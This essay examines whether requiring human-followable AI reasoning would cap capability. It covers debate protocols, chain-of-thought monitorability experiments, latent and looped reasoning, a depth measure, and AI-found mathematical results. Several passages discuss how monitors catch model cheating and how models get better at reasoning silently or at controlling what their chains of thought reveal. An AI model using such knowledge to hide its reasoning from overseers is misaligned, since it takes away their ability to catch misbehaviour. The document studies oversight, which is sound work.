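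*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which Alice defends a claim and Bob challenges it. Suppose the claim is true if most published papers support it. If two-thirds do, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ, the inverse of that fraction, is 4. If only 50 out of 99 do, one wrong paper is enough, and Bob wins outright by showing that Alice's argument is that delicate. Otherwise he picks a paper at random from those that Alice says support her. If she is lying about the majority, he has at least a one in four chance of picking a false subclaim. Over *d* levels of argument, his chance of catching her is at least 1 in ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that means on the order of a thousand debates, each ending in one human judgement, whereas a full search would cover 99⁵, or nearly ten billion, details. This guarantee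 holds for each question, not just on average. The paper also proves that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better.

Under that lower bound, the saving disappears when all *q* steps of an argument must hold, as in a mathematical proof, because ρ then equals *q*. A rule that accepted only answers defended in this sort of debate would reject some correct but delicate arguments unless somebody checked them in full.

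Tests with imperfect judges have had mixed results. In the experiment by Irving and colleagues, a program that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit named it correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used questions about scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped the human judges, but in one condition with AI judges it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), earlier experiments found smaller gains from debate in mathematics and coding than in tasks where the debaters could reveal passages hidden from the judge.

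Irving and colleagues accept that training for debate might make systems weaker, since arguing well may take capacity that a system could have used to find the answer. But they also suggest that looking for objections is a good way to think, and that if debating systems do lag behind, waiting for them would still bring most of the benefit.

### Trusting an answer without following it

Even if all this works and a judge is rightly confident of an answer, it isn't obvious that anybody has followed the reasoning. If Alice had given the correct number of primes below a billion, the judge would have learned that the number was right but not why. Irving and colleagues say that the reason for an answer is the whole tree of possible arguments, and that a debate shows one path through it as evidence about the rest. Zero-knowledge proofs reveal even less. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes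 how they convince a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing about why.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, explicitly aim for "verifiability without transparency". The user decides whether to accept a claim by checking its consequences or its supporting argument, without an account of how the model reached it. A legibility requirement would make that account mandatory. Debate can't guarantee one because, as Barnes and Christiano observe, even an honest debater may reach its view by something like instinct and then need a quite different argument for the judge. Microsoft's draft code would forbid a model that reasoned in neuralese even if it consistently won debates.

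Judges have a practical reason to want more than a trustworthy verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can win honestly and still choose which truths to present, and how to frame them, to serve some other aim. The judge gets the right answer but may also be influenced in ways that serve that aim.

The objection applies less to doubly-efficient debate, which leaves a complete argument for anyone who doubts the verdict. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the alignment researcher Sam Bowman hopes that, for every answer people rely on, a human will have fully understood in some context why it was correct. If a rule accepts an argument humans can follow instead of a record of how the system found the answer, these methods support the view that the rule only adds cost. They give that view little support if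 the rule requires the record itself.

### Cutting long reasoning into steps

A more direct argument is that people can follow any reasoning if it is broken into small enough steps. Every computer, however capable, works by small operations that a person can follow one at a time. Longer reasoning would then take people more time to follow, but it would not be beyond them. Rao's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only short descriptions of whole systems.

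Steps that small explain very little, though. Someone who worked through a language model's multiplications and additions would understand no more than the person doing Deep Blue's arithmetic by hand, and could not finish in a lifetime.

A useful division of the reasoning needs meaningful steps, like the lemmas in a proof, arranged in levels. If ten claims support the conclusion, ten more support each of those, and so on, twelve levels can organise a trillion details. A reader can get from the conclusion to any one of them by reading twelve lists of ten.

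The usual reply is that someone can follow every step and still not understand the whole. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long that comes down to whether one statement about "functors" follows from three others. A reader who has never heard of a functor can see that it does and still not understand the proof. Irving and colleagues also worry about a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can keep only three in mind at once.

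Errors also add up over many steps. Someone who judges each step correctly 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of judging 100 steps without a mistake, if the mistakes are independent. Zhang and colleagues include this problem in their model, where each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass but a true one more likely to fail. They cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

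How much the reply matters depends on the reader's purpose. Checking that every step of a proof holds may be enough to establish that a theorem is true. But an overseer reading an AI agent's plan needs to notice when forty individually harmless purchases add up to a weapon, which checking each purchase separately won't reveal. The upper levels of a well-divided plan would reveal it, provided they describe the lower levels accurately, and the overseer can test that by checking a sample of the lower levels.

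Getting such a division in the first place is harder. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something even when they couldn't write an argument for it in a reasonable time that a layperson could verify step by step. Experts use concepts that draw on years of experience, and explaining those concepts makes the argument enormously longer. Strictly speaking, that only makes *k* very large, but Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no justification small or robust enough for debate to verify.

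### Better readers, and who explains the explainer

People can get help following an AI's reasoning. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives the example of checking a large program written by an AI. People are bad at finding subtle bugs, but if a second AI points to a possible bug, they can much more easily judge whether it is real. Interpretability tools might similarly help people follow latent reasoning by identifying recognisable concepts in a model's internal numbers. If these tools improve as quickly as the systems they explain, a legibility requirement would never exclude the best systems for long.

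The evidence that help from AI models improves human judgement is mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite one study in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. In another, on fact-checking, a model's explanations made people faster but led them to accept convincing but wrong answers.

A helper that can explain a very capable system may have to be very capable itself, and people may then need a second helper to follow the first, and so on. If the requirement also applies to helpers, people must be able to follow each one's reasoning.

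The regress stops wherever a helper produces something that people can check for themselves. A programmer can test a reported bug by running the program, without knowing how the helper found it. But when a helper reports that there are no bugs, the programmer has no similar way to check. Debate is meant to solve this by adding an opponent that is rewarded for exposing whatever the helper missed or hid, so that the opponent's failure to find a flaw is some evidence that the helper was right. Obfuscated arguments weaken that evidence, because they may contain a flaw that the opponent can't find. An honest debater may also be unable to convince the judge that its own argument is open to inspection, even when it is. Assistance probably raises the ceiling, but it isn't guaranteed to keep up with the most capable systems.

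### Rudin's claim about interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, challenges the assumption made so far that the strongest systems are opaque and need explaining, for decisions with serious consequences such as those in healthcare and criminal justice. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that people should build models that are interpretable from the start. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), it is unclear whether such decisions ever require a black box, and most people who use one have never tried to build an interpretable alternative.

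The claim is most convincing for structured data with meaningful features. A table of defendants, for example, might list each person's age and number of previous arrests. Somebody chose those columns because they mean something, so a short rule that combines a few of them has a good chance of matching a neural network. The experiments on tabular data suggest this. Rudin also gives examples from computer vision, but those too are models built for a particular task.

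A general-purpose language model starts from tokens and has to learn which patterns in them matter, so it has no predefined columns to build a readable rule from. Rudin's comparison also needs a fixed question to score both models on, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. People ask a general-purpose model questions that nobody listed in advance, and an interpretable model that matched it on a hundred of them might fail on the next. The result for tables is encouraging, but it gives no estimate of *k* for a system that writes software or plans research.

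Rudin's paper can be cited against a ceiling, but she also warns in it against explaining black boxes after the fact, because this is likely to perpetuate bad practice. That warning counts against assisted readers because, if Rudin is right, a company can't make a latent reasoner acceptable by attaching an explainer to it and has to build a different kind of model. Her complaint that hardly anyone tries to build interpretable models still applies to language models. A developer that has never seriously tried a legible design can't say how much capability it would lose.

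## What followable reasoning costs in current language models

Language-model developers have begun to measure what they give up for legible reasoning. The most useful experiment appears in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). OpenAI trained a family of models, varying the computation used for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, by a factor of about a hundred. It then gave every model the same further training on problems in mathematics, science and programming. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model thinks before answering, and compared how easy the models were to monitor when they were equally capable.

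OpenAI measured capability as the average share of problems solved on three tests, in graduate-level science, competition mathematics and competitive programming. It measured monitorability by having a second model read the first model's work and predict something about its behaviour, such as whether it had cheated on a coding task. In the tests closest to a legibility requirement, human experts listed the few possible ways of solving a problem, and the second model had to work out which steps the first model had taken.

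The monitorability score is the share of guilty cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of guilty cases but wrongly flags 20% of innocent ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and one that flags every case scores zero because it clears no innocent ones.

OpenAI found that developers could generally replace a large model running at low effort with a smaller one running at higher effort that was about as capable and easier to monitor. The smaller model does less computation for each token, so it has to write out more of the thinking that a large model can do before writing anything down.

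Followable reasoning takes extra computation, and the amount depends on how much computation a model does per token and how many tokens it writes. In an invented example, a small model that does a fifth of the computation per token but writes ten times as many tokens uses twice as much in all, so *k* is 2. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, reports that OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than its larger GPT-5.6 Sol at similar performance. Luna would therefore use less computation overall if it needed less than about 56% as much per token as Sol. Raschka doubts that Sol is much harder to interpret just because it writes less, so the comparison illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't measure how much extra computation legibility takes.

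A developer could instead spend the extra computation on letting the large model think for longer, and it would then score slightly higher than the small model. OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" for both the extra computation and this small loss of capability. It also notes that developers may care how long an answer takes, which its comparison leaves out.

The evidence for this result is limited. OpenAI trained each model only once, the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend, and the capability tests resembled the problems the models had trained on. A bigger problem for the question of a ceiling is that the experiment compares a large model at *low* effort with a smaller one that thinks longer. A developer already running its largest model at its highest effort may have no smaller model that can match it, however long the smaller one thinks. The experiment found the tradeoff manageable below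 the frontier, but it doesn't show whether requiring followable reasoning would limit capability at the frontier.

OpenAI also found that asking a model about its answer afterwards makes it easier to monitor and takes less compute. The extra compute is needed only when a developer wants a closer look. Questions such as whether the model had made meaningful use of a hint drew out reasoning that the original chain of thought had left out, especially at low effort. The new information came mostly from the chain of thought the model wrote while considering the question, and much less from its reply.

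### Training models to write readably

In an older experiment, training a model to write solutions that were easier to check limited its gains in accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained language models to solve school mathematics problems. Rewarding only correct answers made the solutions harder for people to check. The researchers then rewarded a strong model for correct solutions that a much weaker model would accept, and trained an adversary to write convincing wrong ones. People working under time limits got better at judging the strong model's solutions, but its accuracy rose only about half as much as when only correct answers were rewarded.

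Today's leading models solve school mathematics problems almost perfectly while writing out steps that anyone can read, so whatever caused the legible model to lose half the gain in 2024 was not a lasting limit on that task.

A model's reasoning can become illegible without anyone intending it. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, examined 14 reasoning models and found that training for correct answers often garbled their reasoning but left their final answers readable. Claude models were the exception. When Jose made models rely only on the legible parts of their reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%.

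The fall suggests that the garbled passages helped the model, but the test removed them without putting readable ones in their place, so the figure doesn't show whether readable passages could have helped as much. Jose's other test is more direct evidence on that point, because when a model attempted the same question repeatedly, its more legible attempts were no less accurate than its less legible ones. Jose also found that legibility got worse on harder questions. This would be expected if staying legible hindered models more as difficulty rose, but it could also come from careless writing that nothing in training discouraged.

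If the problem is only careless writing, extra training of the kind tested in *Monitorability Is Trainable* might fix it. The method rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's own output, so that a reader can better predict what the model will do. It needs no monitor during training, which matters because a model trained against a monitor may learn to write whatever the monitor scores well. The method improved three models whose monitorability had been degraded, one by compression of the text, one by training against a monitor, and one by fine-tuning on synthetic documents. On this evidence, a developer can recover some lost monitorability with one more training stage. But a chain of thought that helps a reader predict the answer may still skip steps that a person would need to follow the reasoning.

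### Reasoning in invented tokens and in loops

Each token of written reasoning takes time and computation. Coconut, a latent reasoning method that Meta published in 2024, avoided much of this by starting training with ordinary written steps and gradually replacing more of them with the model's internal numbers. Coconut and similar methods shortened the reasoning but performed worse than written reasoning, according to *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026). Requiring readable reasoning instead of these methods would therefore have given up only the savings in length.

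Ramji and colleagues, at IBM, built a method that largely removes the disadvantage. Their model reasons in a reserved vocabulary of tokens that mean nothing at the start of training. In their example, a car drives from A to B at 60 km/h, rests for half an hour and returns at 80 km/h, and the whole trip takes four hours. An ordinary model writes *d*/60 + 0.5 + *d*/80 = 4 and works through several lines of algebra to find that A and B are 120 km apart. The new model writes a short string of the reserved tokens, beginning "C AE F A", and then gives the same answer.

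The model learns to use the codes in three stages. First, it is given a problem with the reasoning written out in English, and it produces codes. It then has to answer using only the problem and the codes, so the codes must contain whatever the answer needs from the reasoning. Next, it learns to produce the codes without seeing any English reasoning. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards codes and answers that another model rates highly, which lets the model being trained find codes that work better.

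The model used up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens than written reasoning, with comparable performance on mathematics, following instructions, and questions that require combining several facts. This is probably the clearest measurement of how many extra tokens legibility requires in a model that reasons in language. To reach the same performance, a developer that had to keep the reasoning in English would generate up to 11.6 times as many reasoning tokens, and its users would wait longer because a model produces tokens one at a time. However, 11.6 is the largest reduction, and the total cost would rise by a smaller factor because the model must also read the problem and write the answer.

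Comparable performance also means that, on these tests, the model could do everything in English that it could do with the codes. This is less surprising because the codes began as a compression of English reasoning. Ramji and colleagues hope that the reinforcement learning stage lets a model discover approaches that its English-reasoning teacher would not have taken. If it found much better ones, requiring English would limit the model's performance as well as lengthen its reasoning.

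Other designs keep the written reasoning but do more computation before each token. A looped transformer passes its intermediate numbers through the same layers several times. Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs its 22 layers twice. It does about as much computation as a 44-layer model but stores far fewer weights. Its developers found that a third pass improved the model a little but wasn't worth the extra computation.

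Raschka also reports the fairest available comparison of looped and ordinary models, a September 2026 study called SMELT, which matched them on computation per token, total size and memory use while running. SMELT estimated that looping cuts the training computation needed to predict text equally well by 6.8% to 18%. If a rule forbade looping, a developer would therefore need about 1.07 to 1.22 times as much computation to train an equally good predictor. In the earlier example, where the supply of computation doubles every year, this would mean a delay of about five weeks to three and a half months.

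The full-bandwidth transformer, a design from August 2026, goes further by passing the final internal numbers from each token on to the next, along with the token itself. According to Raschka, this shortened a one-billion-parameter model's reasoning on a mathematics test without reducing accuracy, but the effect disappeared after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The experiment also lacked the obvious comparison with a somewhat larger ordinary model, which might have written less too.

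### The Astra episode

Looping became a public controversy on 1 September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its forthcoming Astra model with "recurrent depth", another name for looping. The report cited an anonymous source with knowledge of the work. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that looping is commercially appealing because a developer can get more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. But looping also lets the model do more of its thinking before it writes anything down. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

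Within hours, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that he wanted to keep confused reporting from setting off a race toward models that can't be monitored. He said the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here means roughly how many calculations a model can do in sequence before it has to write a token. Hashim notes that GPT-4, which dates from 2023, couldn't do much in a single step. If Astra can do at most twice as much, it still has to write down most of a long piece of reasoning.

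Pachocki neither confirmed nor denied that Astra loops its layers. Raschka thinks it very likely does, but points out that the statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. The difference may not matter much for monitoring. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026) cites the argument that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once.

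Greenblatt accepted that the information was useful but worried that OpenAI might be able to raise Astra's number of passes after training, with little or no further work. Developers can't add layers to a finished model in the same way. Pachocki's statement would still be true if OpenAI had set the number of passes low and Astra could loop many more times. Some critics objected more simply that no company should give up any monitorability for performance, because the first to do so weakens the norm for everybody.

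How many passes developers would want a looped model to make is an empirical question. Raschka reports that in one research model with 3.5 billion parameters, performance on a common-sense test levelled off after about eight passes, but school mathematics and programming benefited from more. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* includes an AI-compiled survey of published looped models. In that survey, larger models use fewer passes, and the largest, with 20 billion parameters in total, uses two. If the pattern holds at the frontier, deep looping isn't yet worth the extra compute. But nobody outside the companies knows whether it does, and the survey covers models far smaller than Astra.

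In the system card for Astra, its report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI acknowledged that chain-of-thought monitorability had decreased from earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the card as describing a decrease in how far the chain of thought "contains incriminating information about the model's misbehavior". The cause is disputed. Raschka says the decrease came mostly with shorter, less informative reasoning, which any more capable model might produce. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls the cause unclear but says the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it.

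The episode is weak evidence about how much capability a model loses when its reasoning must be followable. Raschka suspects that better training and data account for most of Astra's performance and that looping helped only a little. If so, OpenAI could have built nearly as good a model without looping. And if shorter reasoning is a by-product of greater ability, a rule against looping would not have stopped the decline.

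### Measuring how much a model can do unwritten

Pachocki's reply treats depth as a number, and researchers at Google DeepMind had already proposed a way to define it. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of calculations, each depending on the one before, that a system can carry out without passing through something people can read. Redwood Research turned the idea into a measure that a developer can work out from a model's design before training it. For a standard transformer, the measure is roughly

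layers × (4⌈log₂ *h*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 17)

where *h* is the length of the list of numbers the model keeps for each token, *n* is the number of tokens in the longest text it can process, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because a computer can add many numbers in a few rounds. To add eight numbers, it adds four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair, which takes three rounds, and log₂ 8 is 3.

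Take a hypothetical model with 64 layers, lists of 8,192 numbers and texts of up to 131,072 tokens. Since 8,192 is 2¹³ and 131,072 is 2¹⁷, each layer has a depth of 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, and the whole model has a depth of 64 × 86 = 5,504. The same formula shows what various changes would do:

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| The model as described | 5,504 |
| Lists twice as long | 5,760 |
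| All layers looped twice | 11,008 |
| 1,000 steps of latent reasoning | 5,504,000 |

Making the model wider hardly changes its depth. Running its layers twice doubles the depth. Latent reasoning like Coconut's multiplies it by the number of steps, because no readable text interrupts the chain of computation. If a group of agents exchanged internal numbers instead of words, the longest chain of those messages would set the group's depth. Redwood reports that no open-source model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and that depth in such models has grown little in recent years. Developers have lengthened reasoning by having models write more.

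Redwood counts a token as readable if the model first learned its meaning from human text or other media, even if later training has garbled how the model uses it. The measure therefore doesn't test whether anybody can understand what a model writes. The garbled reasoning that Jose found would count as readable, while the invented codes from IBM would count as opaque.

It is also unclear how low the number has to be. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* uses an estimate based on time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model can usually complete without writing any reasoning. In tests on openly available models, those with about 1.3 times as many layers had time horizons twice as long. If this held generally, doubling the layers would allow unwritten tasks about six times as long, so a factor of two would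 be less modest than it sounds. The post warns that the estimate is uncertain and presumes that extra loops help less than extra layers. Geoffrey Irving, whose work on debate came up earlier, reports that specialists in the theory of computation think a limit on depth restricts a system much only if the limit is very low.

### Better prediction and less need to write

Models are getting better at reasoning they don't write down, even without changes in architecture. OpenAI researchers studied why in November 2026. Their main variable was perplexity, which measures how unsure a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that learning to predict better underlies much of the progress in AI, and proposes that developers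 compare models by perplexity.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without a chain of thought, and that some architecture changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought shows. The study treats both abilities as imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, and based on them the researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. draganover's post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) gathers further evidence and also finds a strong correlation between lower perplexity and the ability to reason without a chain of thought. In tests at the UK AI Security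 Institute, reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening.

This is more awkward for supporters of a legibility requirement than looping is. A company can avoid looping and lose perhaps a fifth of its training efficiency at worst, but it can't realistically give up better prediction, which is a large part of what makes the next model more capable.

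OpenAI's earlier results were more encouraging. In December 2025, it reported that two of its large reinforcement learning runs had done no real damage to monitorability, which had even risen in their early stages. It acknowledged that much larger runs might turn out differently. OpenAI's study tested whether a monitor could tell what a model had done, while the other study mainly tested what a model could do without writing. Both results can hold, because a model may keep writing down reasoning that it could do silently.

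### A multiplier or a widening gap

The experiments that matched models on performance all found a multiplier. The largest was IBM's 11.6. In the example where computation doubles annually, it would mean a delay of about three and a half years for a developer that already used all its computation to generate reasoning. That is a long time in AI, but the developer could still reach the same capability after the delay.

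However, matching models on performance partly determines the result, because comparing two designs at a score both can reach always gives a finite *k*. To find a ceiling, researchers would have to push the stronger design to scores that the legible one can't reach at any length of reasoning. Latent designs aren't strong enough for that yet. Most published ones are small, and the best roughly match written reasoning on ordinary tests.

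The case for a widening gap is therefore indirect, but it has some merit. Suppose a rule limited how much a model could do without writing out its reasoning. Improvements in pretraining would eventually take the best models past that limit. To comply, a developer would have to stay with a weaker predictor and let it write for longer, which is the tradeoff OpenAI measured in 2025. Each new generation of unrestricted models would leave the permitted predictor further behind, so *k* would grow, and at some point longer writing might no longer make up the difference. Under that rule, the requirement would become a de facto cap, which could rise only if the rule changed or somebody found a way to improve prediction without also improving silent reasoning.

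A rule that required only an adequate written account, regardless of what the model could do without writing it down, would not have this effect. The developer could keep the better predictor and pay for the extra tokens, and perhaps for another stage of training to keep the text informative. As long as that training worked, the rule would only multiply the developer's costs. So far, researchers have tested such training on a few deliberately damaged models and some ordinary ones, none of them at the frontier.

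One experiment that a large developer could run would change my reading. The developer would train latent and legible designs at several sizes, with equal care, and plot *k* against capability up to the hardest tests available. A flat curve would mean that legibility is an ordinary engineering overhead. If the curve bent sharply upwards, as in the invented table at the start, it would be the first direct evidence that the requirement is a cap.

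## Whether people can follow results they could not have found

Nobody has run that experiment, but mathematics and chess offer other evidence, because AI systems in both fields already produce results that people had looked for and failed to find. If people could understand only slightly more than they can discover, they would struggle to follow these results. Mathematicians had many chances to try following such results in 2026, and some recorded their experiences.

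### A counterexample explained in a day

On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the AI system Claude Fable. The conjecture concerns rules that use only addition and multiplication to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. Such a rule is locally reversible if two different inputs close to each other never give the same output. According to the conjecture, every locally reversible rule of this kind is reversible everywhere, meaning that no two different inputs give the same output.

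The counterexample is a rule that takes three numbers and fits on three lines. Anyone who remembers school algebra can confirm by substitution that the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). A longer but routine calculation confirms that the rule is locally reversible. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report that they checked the counterexample on the day it was announced, using a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language.

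None of this explained why the formulas worked. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao points out that about 1,300 coefficients have to cancel for the rule to be locally reversible, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Written as bare formulas, the example looks like a "massive miracle". Yet by the day after the announcement, mathematicians had a geometric explanation, and Tao wrote it up with as few unexplained coincidences as he could.

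The explanation starts from multiplying polynomials. For example, *x*³ − 6*x*² + 11*x* − 6 equals (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3), so it can be split into a linear factor and a quadratic one in three ways. Someone who sees only the product can't tell which pair produced it. But if they know that the linear factor is close to *x* − 1, and the other roots are well away from 1, they can recover the pair exactly. Multiplication of this kind can be reversed locally but not globally, as a counterexample requires.

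The pairs of factors form a curved space with too many dimensions, so the last step is to find a three-dimensional slice that ordinary coordinates can describe. Tao proves by calculation that one type of slice works, but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. So a leading mathematician could follow every line of the argument and still find one step surprising.

### Simpler proofs within days

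The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a problem called 3-SAT. You have *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The problem is to decide whether some setting of the variables meets every condition. There are 2ⁿ possible settings. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but the hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero.

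OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had refuted the hypothesis. The model's algorithm takes roughly 2 to the power of *n* × (log log *n*) / √(log *n*) steps, ignoring constants. The fraction that multiplies *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed *c*. Anthropic posted its own refutation the next day.

By 28 October, two computer scientists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had posted follow-up proofs that aimed for simplicity rather than the fastest algorithm. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow advised readers who wanted to understand the result to start with O'Donnell's. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they call elementary and self-contained. By their account, which Cook (2026) quotes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, the main ideas were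 their own, but they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem, try out constructions and turn sketches into proofs.

The search behind the result was far longer than these proofs. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with 14 million output tokens and no human input. At about three-quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about four months of full working days to read them all. An online archive lists human understanding of the paper as "some parts".

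Mazor and Pass's readers can understand why the hypothesis is false without reading any of those tokens. But they are following an argument that two people built in a different way, already knowing the answer. Their success is good evidence that people can understand the result, but it is no evidence about whether anyone could have followed the models' own reasoning during the search, which is what an overseer reading a chain of thought would want to do.

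People also could not judge the algorithm by running it. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even its best version tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input. The proof is therefore the only evidence that the algorithm is ever faster than trying every possibility.

### Papers that experts could hardly read

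Other results have been harder to follow. OpenAI released 712 papers on 6 October, and the next day the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. She found the proof of the conjecture impossible to read without AI help, and described unexplained references to earlier work and a "completely new bizarre code" at its centre.

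Some of that difficulty came from bad writing. When Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra model for a clear statement of what one component did, it assembled the answer from claims scattered across the paper. Gasarch (2026) reports in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that Fortnow asked Claude for a better version of the whole proof and got one. Gasarch expects people to produce readable and enlightening accounts, but says several times that this will take time.

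The October release also contained a faster way to multiply matrices, the tables of numbers from the earlier example of an interactive proof. For two tables with *n* rows and columns, OpenAI's method takes about *n*^(9/4) multiplications. For the thousand-row tables in that example, that is under six million, compared with a billion by the school method, ignoring constant factors, which may be enormous. Within three weeks, the computer scientist Amir Shpilka had written a guide to the method, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026).

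On 24 November, OpenAI followed this with a proof that no method can have a smaller exponent. The proof is 111 pages long, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). Impossibility proofs tend to be harder to digest than new methods because they must rule out every method anyone might invent. Aaronson had never expected a lower bound of this kind to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), written the day after the proof came out, he accepts that AI is solving dozens of great open problems but thinks people might take years to understand the solutions.

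On 2 December, Anthropic posted a much shorter paper, five pages signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space keeps some smaller part of the space within itself, as rotating a ball keeps its axis in place. The paper constructs a counterexample, so the answer is no. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed proof checkers.

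| Problem | What AI produced | Length | Time until people could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture | A counterexample | Three lines of formulas | One day |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | An algorithm that refutes it | 18 pages in the elementary version | Two days for the first simpler proofs |
| Matrix multiplication | A faster method, then a proof that no exponent is smaller | 111 pages for the second proof | Three weeks for the method; too early to say for the second proof |
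| Invariant subspace problem | A counterexample | Five pages | Too early to say |

Human proofs can take much longer than this to digest. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow describes how, as a student in 1985, he checked every step of a manuscript by Johan Håstad. When he started presenting the details, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition, which he didn't have. He felt he really understood the result only years later, after he and a colleague wrote a different proof. He gave up on fully understanding some other famous theorems, even after hearing their authors explain them, and trusts that other people have read the proofs. A legibility requirement strict enough to exclude the October papers would probably also have excluded a good deal of human mathematics when it was new.

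The table makes AI mathematics look easier to follow than it is, though. Experts began with the most famous problems, and a paper gets into a comparison like this because somebody managed to explain it. Nobody has done that for most of the 712 papers. People also posed these problems in terms they already used, so the answers had to connect somewhere with familiar ideas. Gasarch accepts that AI has so far mostly combined known ideas. If future systems develop their own concepts and build on them for a few hundred papers before anybody catches up, a reader will have to learn much more before reaching the first unfamiliar theorem.

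### Proofs too long for one reader

Mathematicians argued about proofs that nobody could follow in full long before AI wrote any. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by reducing all possible maps to nearly two thousand configurations, which a computer took more than a thousand hours to check. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that no mathematician had surveyed the whole proof. He argued that people who accepted it were relying partly on a kind of experiment rather than on reasoning they had followed.

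People could follow the plan of the proof and work through any single configuration, but not all of them. In 1997, four mathematicians published a version with only 633 configurations, but they still needed a computer. A rule that one person must follow every step would have excluded this theorem for decades, although the method behind it is fairly easy to explain.

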